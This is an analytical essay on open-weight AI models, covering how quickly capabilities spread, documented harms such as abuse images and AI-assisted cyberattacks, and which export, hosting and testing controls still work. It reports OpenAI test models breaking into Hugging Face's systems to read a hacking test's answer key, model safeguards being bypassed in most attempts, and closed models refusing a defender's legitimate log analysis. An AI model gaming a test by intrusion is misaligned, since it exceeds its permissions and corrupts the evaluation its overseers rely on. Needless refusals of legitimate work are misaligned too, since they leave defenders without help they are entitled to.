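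How quickly a frontier model loses share depends heavily on the use. Its share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but does not decline in translation. One explanation is that older models already translate well enough, while programmers keep finding uses for better ones. Buyers on OpenRouter switch more easily than most, so the advantage of being first probably lasts longer elsewhere. But the figures suggest that a company keeps that advantage only by continuing to release better models.

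### Secret methods and copied answers

In the calculations so far, every developer benefits from the same improvements in method. But leading companies now publish much less than they did. If they kept every new method secret, a developer with a fixed budget would gain only from cheaper chips. Reaching the leader's year-three level would then take about 21 years instead of 5.5.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It tries to separate progress that everyone shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress alone made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. That rate is enough to support the middle row of the table of waits.

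Some companies also used computing much more efficiently than others. Microsoft got as much performance from each unit of computing as small developers got from about 60. But these advantages mattered mostly for smaller models. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. This is evidence against the idea that a clever laboratory can lead for long without many chips, though the data end before most reasoning models and before Kimi K3.

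Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of a company's own technology, so some of that technology is distillation. Distillation makes secrecy less effective, because a student model can gain the results of a method even if its developer doesn't know the method. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent as much computing to train.

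*Catch-up* progress, which includes such shortcuts, therefore seems faster than progress at the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute used to reach each score on Artificial Analysis's index between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell 16-fold a year at the median and nearly 60-fold by a weighted average. At 16-fold, with cheaper chips added, the developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget would catch up in 2.2 years instead of 4.6.

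The method is shaky, as one critic pointed out in the comments. Results for individual score levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Newer models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less computing for training partly because they use more for each answer. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

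### If small developers gain less, or spending stops growing

Better methods may also help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past decade's gains to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. For training runs as small as 10¹⁶ calculations, the gain over ten years may have been only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field.

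Taken at face value, that is 1.35-fold a year for the small developer. But 10¹⁶ calculations cost about ten cents at the prices Gundlach and colleagues use, so hardly any real developer works at that scale. Epoch AI says the same research implies gains of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ calculations, but cautions that this extrapolates from experiments 100,000 times smaller. A developer with a modest budget probably falls between the two rates. Fogelson and colleagues note that such a disadvantage has the same effect as faster spending by the leader. Their theorems still hold, but the gap closes later.

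The leader's spending can't keep growing at its present rate either, because the supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of that supply, continued fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

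If the leader stopped increasing its budget, the fixed-budget developer would stop falling further behind but would not catch up. In the illustrative case, the leader is spending 64 times as much as the other developer after year three. If its budget stays at that level, both developers improve fourfold a year from then on, and the lag stays at log 64 ÷ log 4 = 3 years.

Progress might also slow for both of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving, however good the algorithms became. A small developer could then wait much longer than the table suggests for a threshold capability to become affordable.

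Convergence can take decades even where it is certain in theory. Gundlach and colleagues also tried an older scaling law in which loss falls much more slowly as compute grows (an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155). Under that law, the gap peaks after nine or ten years and takes about 25 years to fall to half its peak, compared with about nine under the newer law. Fogelson and colleagues accept that frontier models may pull further ahead in the meantime, leaving regulators facing a few dominant developers for a substantial period.

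## Harms and defences that open-weight models already make possible

People who download open-weight models can use them without waiting for training to get cheaper. Offenders already use these models to make abuse images and attack computer systems, and security teams use them to investigate attacks. Some of these uses depend less on open weights than others, because closed models or older tools could have done some of the same work.

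### Abuse images

Open weights are most firmly tied to sexual abuse images of children. British analysts who search for such material assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before, and 65 percent of the videos fell into the most severe legal category. In the first half of 2026 the foundation assessed another 6,310 images, 40 percent more than in all of 2025, as *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports. (The comparison apparently leaves out videos, since the 2025 total without them is about 4,600.)

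AI-generated material is still a small share of what the foundation finds. The counts also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, so they are more reliable as evidence that the problem is growing than as a measure of how fast.

In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) relays the Internet Watch Foundation's explanation that open models are offenders' "tool of choice" because they run offline on the offender's own device, where nobody moderates requests or looks for criminal content. Offenders also adapt the models and trade the results. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 adapted models, some of which produced likenesses of identified victims. The foundation describes such model files as highly resilient to removal.

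Offenders can also get abuse images without downloading a model. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes companion chatbot sites that generate them during a conversation, and apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual image or video. Members of the public reached some of the chatbot sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. The operators of these sites and apps may be running open models themselves. Convincing face-swaps also existed before the current video models.

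But a hosted service has an operator who can block requests and whom the police can look for. Nobody knows how many of the images depend on open weights. The foundation says only that the open video models released in 2025 "may also have contributed" to that year's rise in videos.

### More attacks, mostly on old weaknesses

Computer attacks are less directly linked to open weights. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The agency, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, said attackers combine widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The frameworks are harnesses for agents, and developers wrote many of them to help companies test their own defenses. The resellers sell unauthorized access to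 models that run on somebody else's machines.

The agency doesn't say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, which presumably often means closed models. If every open model vanished, some attackers would move to the resellers. They would keep the frameworks but pay more and risk losing their accounts, though the distillation campaigns against Claude showed that a determined customer can keep opening new ones.

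Attackers could also have carried out any of these attacks without AI, but they would have been slower and probably couldn't have carried out as many. The NCSC found no new kind of weakness in these incidents, and it says standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. But an agent is cheap to run, searches exhaustively and doesn't get tired, so it can find in minutes a mistake that might have gone unnoticed for years.

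Three weeks earlier, the same agency's annual report had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering. This is compatible with the later report, because agents can find more victims through old flaws while newly discovered ones go largely unused.

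There is more direct evidence that criminals are interested in particular open models. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's restrictions. These discussions don't show that anyone used the model in an attack, and GuidePoint has a reason to report them because it sells protection. Still, nine days is very little time for defenders to prepare.

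### Turning published fixes into attacks

Z.ai trained the next version, GLM-5.3, specifically to find security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks in August and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two months later, a team at Epoch AI reported what an unsophisticated attacker could do with the model.

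In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to exploit the patch gap, the time between when a developer publishes a security fix and when users receive it. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in the open, so anyone can read a fix before it ships and work out which flaw it repairs. This used to take considerable time and expertise. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours for each Firefox version and only the information that was public when that version came out. It built a working exploit for all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, the fastest in 12 hours. Each exploit was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

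Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but that is the cost of one more attack once everything is in place. The team spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, or at least $17,000 for each of the six successful attacks. A first attacker would pay something between those two per-attack costs, and later ones could pay close to $1,000 if somebody shared the setup.

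The team spent about another $100,000 trying to compromise Google's Chrome browser with GLM-5.3, but failed. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on October 27. The fix should make further attacks of this kind harder.

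The experiment relied on open weights less than it might seem, because the team paid hosting companies, including Z.ai, to run GLM-5.3. Those companies could have refused the requests, but none did. The team had described the work as a security exercise, but its requests otherwise looked like a real attacker's. Open weights would matter more if hosts started to refuse, because an attacker could run the model privately instead.

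Closed models had already shown the underlying ability. Anthropic demonstrated that Mythos could turn fixes for Windows into attacks even though Windows' source code isn't public. The company argues that its safeguards keep customers from doing the same. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic, however, and were testing a competitor's model. According to Fortune (2026), the June export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed reports that someone had found a way around Fable's own cyber safeguards. Keeping a model closed makes an attack like the one on Firefox harder, though not impossible, and lets the developer repair a safeguard that fails.

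### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an autonomous agent entered part of Hugging Face's internal systems, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved between several groups of machines over a weekend. This was the best-documented AI-driven attack of the year, and the attacker was not an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports no sign that the intruder altered any public models or datasets.

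At that point the company didn't know whether the intruder was an open-weight model or a closed one that somebody had jailbroken. The following Tuesday, OpenAI identified the intruders as two models it was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model it called even more capable (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). The models were taking a hacking test and broke in to read its answer key. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that this took them hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

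An open-weight model also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's security team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The team first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from being sent outside the company.

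Commentators drew different lessons from the episode. Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese ones accept. But Hugging Face said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and recommended that companies choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

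Sacks is right about the harm in this case, but a defender could avoid it without open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programs that give selected defenders access to their models' cyber abilities. Faster approval during an emergency would have met most of Hugging Face's need, though the company would still have had to send its log outside. Such programs also exclude some researchers. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access than those who study defense. They can use an open model without asking for permission.

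### Finding the flaws first

Defenders also use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Schneier cited the Czech company Aisle, which reproduced Mythos's findings with a smaller model, to argue that holding Mythos back achieved little.

How far the example supports Schneier depends on how the company did it. Finding a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, because the searcher knows that it exists and may know which part of the program to examine. A small model that recognizes a flaw in a few hundred lines of code might miss it among millions, or raise too many false alarms for anyone to check. As Schneier argues, a good harness can narrow the search. But a small model in such a harness would have to find new flaws to show that it can replace a large one. The Epoch AI test is better evidence for that, because GLM-5.3 had to get past protections that the published fix didn't help it with.

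The largest results defenders have reported came from a restricted model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, so defenders who relied on open models in the summer of 2026 had a tool closer to Opus 4.6 than to Mythos Preview. The scans may have differed in scope, so the twelve-to-one ratio of fixes is only a rough guide to the gap between the models.

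Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April through a program for trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 came out about four months later, and Fasano and colleagues describe that gap as the head start the restricted release was meant to provide. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a longer gap. On Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. By either estimate, restricting the closed model delayed attackers without stopping them and gave defenders time to find vulnerabilities.

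Finding a flaw first doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and every published fix gives attackers' models information about the flaw. The head of the NCSC said in November that developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in the previous month. Suppose a fix is public for seven days before it ships, and an attacker's model needs two days to exploit the flaw. Users are then exposed for five days. If the developer ships the fix within two days of publishing it, that exposure disappears, at least until models get faster. Ament and colleagues recommend shortening this gap and also suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

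They don't say whether open models favor attack or defense overall. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defensive systems aren't yet reliable.

### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is much weaker, because it mostly concerns what models write rather than what people have done with it. The poliovirus instructions that CivAI obtained are an example. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss compared it only with other existing models, so it did not establish how dangerous those models were.

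The important measure is how much further a person gets with the model than without it. Researchers could give one group of novices an open model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well each completes a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. A test of written answers can't replace such a trial, because it doesn't show whether someone can handle the materials or notice that an experiment has gone wrong, and much of the knowledge it covers may already be in textbooks.

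In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds the history of bioterrorism somewhat reassuring. The median attack on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state actors killed no one, and the list omits people whom the police caught before they released anything. He adds that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread widely enough to kill on a large scale. But the median is of little use for judging a danger that lies mainly in one exceptional attack. The people on the list also had no AI assistant to answer their questions, and such an assistant might help future attackers avoid their failures.

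A trained biologist could find the relevant knowledge without AI, so the main concern is people who lack the training. An open model might matter more to them than it does in hacking, because closed developers heavily restrict biology questions. Alexander notes that Claude Fable readily refuses such questions, but this reflects Anthropic's concerns and doesn't measure how much an unrestricted model would help. On present evidence, the help could be negligible for most novices or already serious for a few.

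### Whether to wait for a warning

Alexander expects open-weight models to cause harm and still opposes putting political effort into banning them now. He argues that people resist making sacrifices to prevent a danger that hasn't arrived, but react strongly once it has. He therefore thinks campaigners should demand action in advance only where the first warning would come too late, as with a takeover by a superintelligent AI that hid its intentions until it was ready. He thinks hacking would give enough warning, because criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and governments would then ban open weights, long before the internet collapsed.

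He applies the same reasoning to biology. He argues that before AI makes an attack a thousand times more effective, it will make one twice as effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects this to be enough to make a government panic. Until then, supporters of open weights have a chance to prove him wrong, which he thinks they deserve because open weights are one of the few ways for ordinary people to own the AI they depend on. The supporters would also be hard to defeat, since more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed a letter supporting open weights.

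Alexander names the strongest objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the interval between a twofold and a thousandfold increase. Some simple arithmetic shows what this depends on. If attempts occur at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in an interval of *T* years is

*P*(no attempt) = e^(−*r* × *T*).

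Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine doublings. At one doubling every four months, the interval would last three years. If AI sped this up to one doubling every six weeks or so, it would last one year. These doubling times and the rates of attempts below are not measurements.

| Attempts per year | Chance of no warning in one year | Chance of no warning in three years |
|---|---|---|
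| 0.5 | 61% | 22% |
| 1 | 37% | 5% |

Alexander replies that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which means moving from the first row to the second. This reduces the risk of missing the warning a good deal if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, more than a third of that risk remains even after the attack rate doubles. He also expects hacking alone to alarm people enough.

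People also have to recognize a warning. Hugging Face couldn't tell what kind of model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, which someone running an open model at home will not do. And people don't always respond to a warning with restrictions. Sacks concluded from the July break-in that American models should refuse less.

Alexander's opponents can also accept his prediction about governments and still reject his conclusion, because a ban that follows the first disaster can't remove copies that people already have. How much this matters depends on how long a model stays dangerous. An old hacking model becomes less useful as defenders repair the flaws it can find, if users install the repairs. An image model stays just as useful to offenders. The warning about such images came years ago, and Britain has since made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to generate them, yet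 the count for the first half of 2026 exceeded that for all of 2025. Biology may be more like images than software in this respect. If a released model could already guide a novice through making a pathogen, nobody could withdraw that help later, and a vaccine or treatment might take much longer to reach people than a browser update.

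## Which controls still work after diffusion

Governments can't recall released models, so they need something else to control. The options act on different things, and open weights weaken some of them far more than others, although Schneier calls nearly all of them futile.

| Measure | What it acts on | How open weights weaken it | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | The frontier | Very little, since weights supply no computing power | Countries that make advanced chips |
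| Limits on hosted models | Use | Users can switch to an open model a few months behind | The developer's own country |
| Defenses against distillation | The lag | Open models can also serve as teachers | The leading developers |
| Rules for cloud hosts and repositories | Use | People can run and share copies privately | Countries with large hosts |
| Procurement limits | Use | Companies can adopt a model without buying or registering it | The government doing the buying |
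| Testing before release | Copies, before they spread | One untested release supplies everybody | Every country with a strong open developer |
| Limits on the largest training runs | The frontier | Developers can start from a finished model | Countries with large clusters |

### Chips

Chinese companies can get around chip controls through smuggling and by renting servers abroad. Access to as much computing power as the cluster that reportedly trained Kimi K3 can keep a developer close behind the frontier without giving it the means to lead.

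This may explain why two assessments of the controls sound so different. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies American competition with China, is mostly concerned with who leads. In April 2026 it concluded that the United States and its allies still hold the key chokepoints. It argued that China can't make frontier chips at the scale or quality it wants, and that gaps in American policy and enforcement have wasted much of this advantage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) focuses mostly on who can follow. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive models.

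In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) calls the chip restrictions "expensive speed bumps". He cites a study of a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China. Imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the restricted technologies. He expects the same result with AI chips, and adds that China has plenty of electricity to run weaker chips in larger numbers.

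Stout is probably right about the direction, but Epoch AI's projections imply that Huawei will still produce only about a hundredth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. On that forecast, the delay lasts for years. Moonshot ran short of capacity after K3's launch and dropped the Indonesian deal because of a new American rule, which also suggests that the controls have a real effect.

### What export law can reach

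Khawam proposes applying export controls at the right points. Those points have to come before a model's weights are published, because afterward there is no shipment to stop. Besides chips, the American government has tried controlling the weights of closed models and access to models that stay on their developers' machines.

The first attempt was the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. As the law firm King & Spalding explains, it covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and excluded open-weight models. Officials judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. The rule also set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad and for building large computing clusters there.

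A second exemption, described by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, covered closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if they exceeded the threshold. This was sensible, since restricting a model accomplishes little when anyone can download a better one. But it also meant that the rule could delay the spread of an ability at most until open-weight models caught up. If they lagged by six months, a model that needed a license in January would be exempt by July. The Commerce Department began withdrawing the rule in May 2025 and told its staff not to enforce it, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

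In June 2026 the Commerce Department turned to restricting access to models, with the order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license without setting a general rule. Fortune reported that it applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to models and to providing access to them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order.

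The department revoked the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to sustain such a restriction while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. The timing gives this some support, since Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts that model within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price.

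But in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier, and well behind Mythos Preview on attacks against Chrome. People who lost access to Mythos 5 couldn't download an equally capable model. The government also lifted the order only after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so it may have got much of what it wanted. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, seems to see the episode that way. In *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Stan (2026) reports his view that export controls can restrain the labs.

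The order shows that a government can take a closed frontier model off the market within hours. It was also blunt, cutting off American customers who used the models for defense along with everyone else.

Members of Congress proposed more orderly ways to do this in two bills from the summer of 2026, which thezvi describes in *AI #179 Part 2*. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large providers to be able to stop running a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. The FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would create an emergency shutdown power and require safety reports, including on models that companies use only internally. It would also permanently override state laws, which thezvi considers a major drawback if the federal official in charge turns out not to be interested in enforcement.

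The Kill Switch Act exempts open-weight models because nobody can comply with it for those models. thezvi still supports the bill, but objects that open models get special treatment for lacking a safety feature. The exemption could encourage a company to publish weights to avoid having to comply, but the effect is probably small, since a company that publishes its best model gives up much of the revenue from selling access to it.

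### Distillation, hosts and repositories

Instead of export controls, Stout favors policing the services through which developers sell their models. The developer sees new accounts, payments and patterns of queries long before a regulator can, so it can usually stop large-scale copying at the lowest cost. He adds that restricting open models while tolerating weak security would protect the leading companies from the consequences of their mistakes.

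Developers have weaker incentives to block copying than this implies. Each one pays for its own defenses, but a copier that Anthropic shuts out can turn to OpenAI or Google. Sharing information about suspicious accounts reduces this problem. The House report of November 2026 recommends sharing threat information and imposing costs on illicit extraction. Even if defenses were perfect, copiers could still train on the outputs of open-weight models, so defenses can lengthen the lag but can't keep an ability scarce forever.

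Lawfare reported in the summer of 2026 that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The administration was also reportedly considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which would require licenses for American exports to the company.

Stout explains that a designation would do little to stop downloads because it restricts what Americans may supply to Moonshot, not what they may take from it. Export regulations also generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain freely. The government could try an emergency economic powers law instead, but that law exempts informational materials. Courts relied on this exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

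Hosting rules have a better chance of affecting use, especially of the largest models. Kimi K3 needs about 24 chips to run, so most people will rent access from a hosting company. That company can check its customers and refuse dangerous requests, though none of the hosts in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment refused. Requiring some proof of identity before allowing weeks of automated hacking would at least make such attacks harder to carry out.

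These rules do much less to control small models. An offender who generates abuse images on a home computer doesn't need a host, and takedown notices don't remove files shared by torrent. An earlier American proposal would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. It never took effect, and the government later revoked the executive order behind it. Such a rule would affect the development of stronger models as well as the use of existing ones, because an outsider without chips has to rent them to train a stronger model.

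### What governments and their contractors buy

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. They warn that removing the models once they are established would also take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

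The committees obtained figures on Airbnb's and DoorDash's use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb uses a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another version to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model, which is built into a larger system, could take six months.

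Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models, and one group of the committees' recommendations is about finding out which models are in use. Suppliers may not know either, because other developers can adapt and rename a model before it reaches them.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customer data to China. Because nobody can recall released weights, neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch those copies off. They could withhold the next version, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would leave Airbnb with an aging model and about six months of work, which is a nuisance but much less serious than losing a telephone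 network. A hidden flaw in the weights is a better reason for caution, since ordinary tests may not find it.

Procurement rules are probably the easiest of these measures to adopt, because a government can choose its own suppliers without another country's consent. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings and Daniel Remler of CNAS both consider them more workable than a ban. But the rules barely affect criminals, who don't seek federal contracts. The House report describes an attacker who used an open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several South Korean banks in the fall of 2026.

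The committees also want the United States to build its own competitive open-weight models, and Hedlin makes a similar case on safety grounds. This could move businesses away from Chinese models, but attackers will still be able to use those models. They will also have more models to choose from unless the American ones have safeguards that survive retraining.

### Testing before publication

Testing is the only measure in the table aimed directly at preventing a dangerous open release. In July 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, advised against restricting open weights "at this time", according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency looked at marginal risk, the danger open weights add to what already exists, and recommended continued monitoring in case that risk changed.

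Models have become much better at hacking since then. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order that led to a system of federal testing. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this system de facto licensing and notes that the administration hasn't published the framework, so it is unclear which models it covers.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that such reviews should apply to open-weight models too, and that they will be ineffective unless governments restrict the models that fail. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the site dri.es, supports blocking a release only when rules for products and their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. It accepts that the best argument for blocking a release is that it can't be undone. A similar proposal in Just Security recommends matching how each model is released to its risk, because attempts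 to keep public information from particular countries would not reliably work.

To be useful, a test has to measure the model as attackers will modify it. The House report puts the cost of stripping safeguards from Z.ai's latest open model at a few thousand dollars in computing power. Evaluators should therefore spend at least that much trying to remove safeguards. For models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, they should also try to restore abilities that the developer filtered out. The government also needs a fixed standard of danger that doesn't loosen each time a foreign model is released.

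American law may limit what the government can do with the results. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights as speech, but they consider a requirement for official permission to release them a prior restraint. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop a publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but still recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. Testing with a short deadline and a quick court appeal would be easier to defend than an open-ended power to refuse release.

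### The letter and Dean Ball's argument

The reported plans against Chinese models prompted an industry campaign in July 2026. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed later. Anthropic had not signed when thezvi wrote about the letter, and some commentators admired the company for not signing.

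thezvi thinks the letter's case for safety confuses open weights with open-source software. Many programmers can read source code and repair a flaw, but nobody can read a dangerous ability off a list of 2.8 trillion numbers. He also points to the signers' interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run every model and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both benefit when the models themselves are free.

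Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, responded to Kimi K3 by arguing against open weights on economic grounds. Stout quotes him as calling them "inherently decelerationist", because they discourage investment in frontier models, and as predicting that a world dominated by them ends in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

Stout answers that a cheap commodity doesn't need a state to supply it. Linux is free, and companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it. He also sees a contradiction in Ball's position. Customers will keep paying for frontier models, and investment will continue, if those models remain much more valuable than the free ones, and if customers prefer the free models, the extra ability wasn't worth the price.

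Ball could escape this dilemma if customers value the best model highly but only for a short time, as the quick turnover on OpenRouter suggests. If open-weight models shortened that time further, a company might not recover the cost of training a model, even one its customers had gladly paid for. Companies' continued spending suggests this hasn't happened yet.

If Ball's first claim is right and open weights reduce investment at the frontier, they slow the arrival of more dangerous models but also make existing ones impossible to withdraw. Someone who, like danielms, would limit frontier development without banning open-weight models might accept that tradeoff.

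### Limits on the largest training runs

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill with such a limit on September 3, 2026, with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor, MeriTalk reports. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. People who violate either could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The level of support for the bill is unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

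The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, or could do after easy modification. The definition includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and some people would say that models already on sale do this. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It could do this for a closed model on a company's own machines, but not for a model with public weights, so the ban depends on the pause working first.

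Inspectors can't measure the abilities of a model before it exists. A limit on training therefore needs a substitute they can check in advance, usually the number of calculations. Training takes about six calculations for each weight used on each token, so DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations,

spread over 2.66 million chip-hours. At the same rate, a run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 81 million chip-hours. The table gives the time that a hidden cluster of similar chips would need. The last column assumes that better methods make training three times as efficient each year.

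| Chips in hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁶ calculations | Time to reach the same ability three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.2 years | 4 months |
| 20,000 | 5.5 months | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 34 days | 30 hours |

At first, inspectors would only have to find clusters of many thousands of chips, which use a great deal of power and are hard to hide. Three years later, a thousand chips would be enough, and newer chips would shorten the times further.

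Even the diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may be too high for some purposes. Kimi K3's pre-training probably stayed below it. Moonshot hasn't published the number of training tokens, but K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, ten times as many as K2 was trained on.

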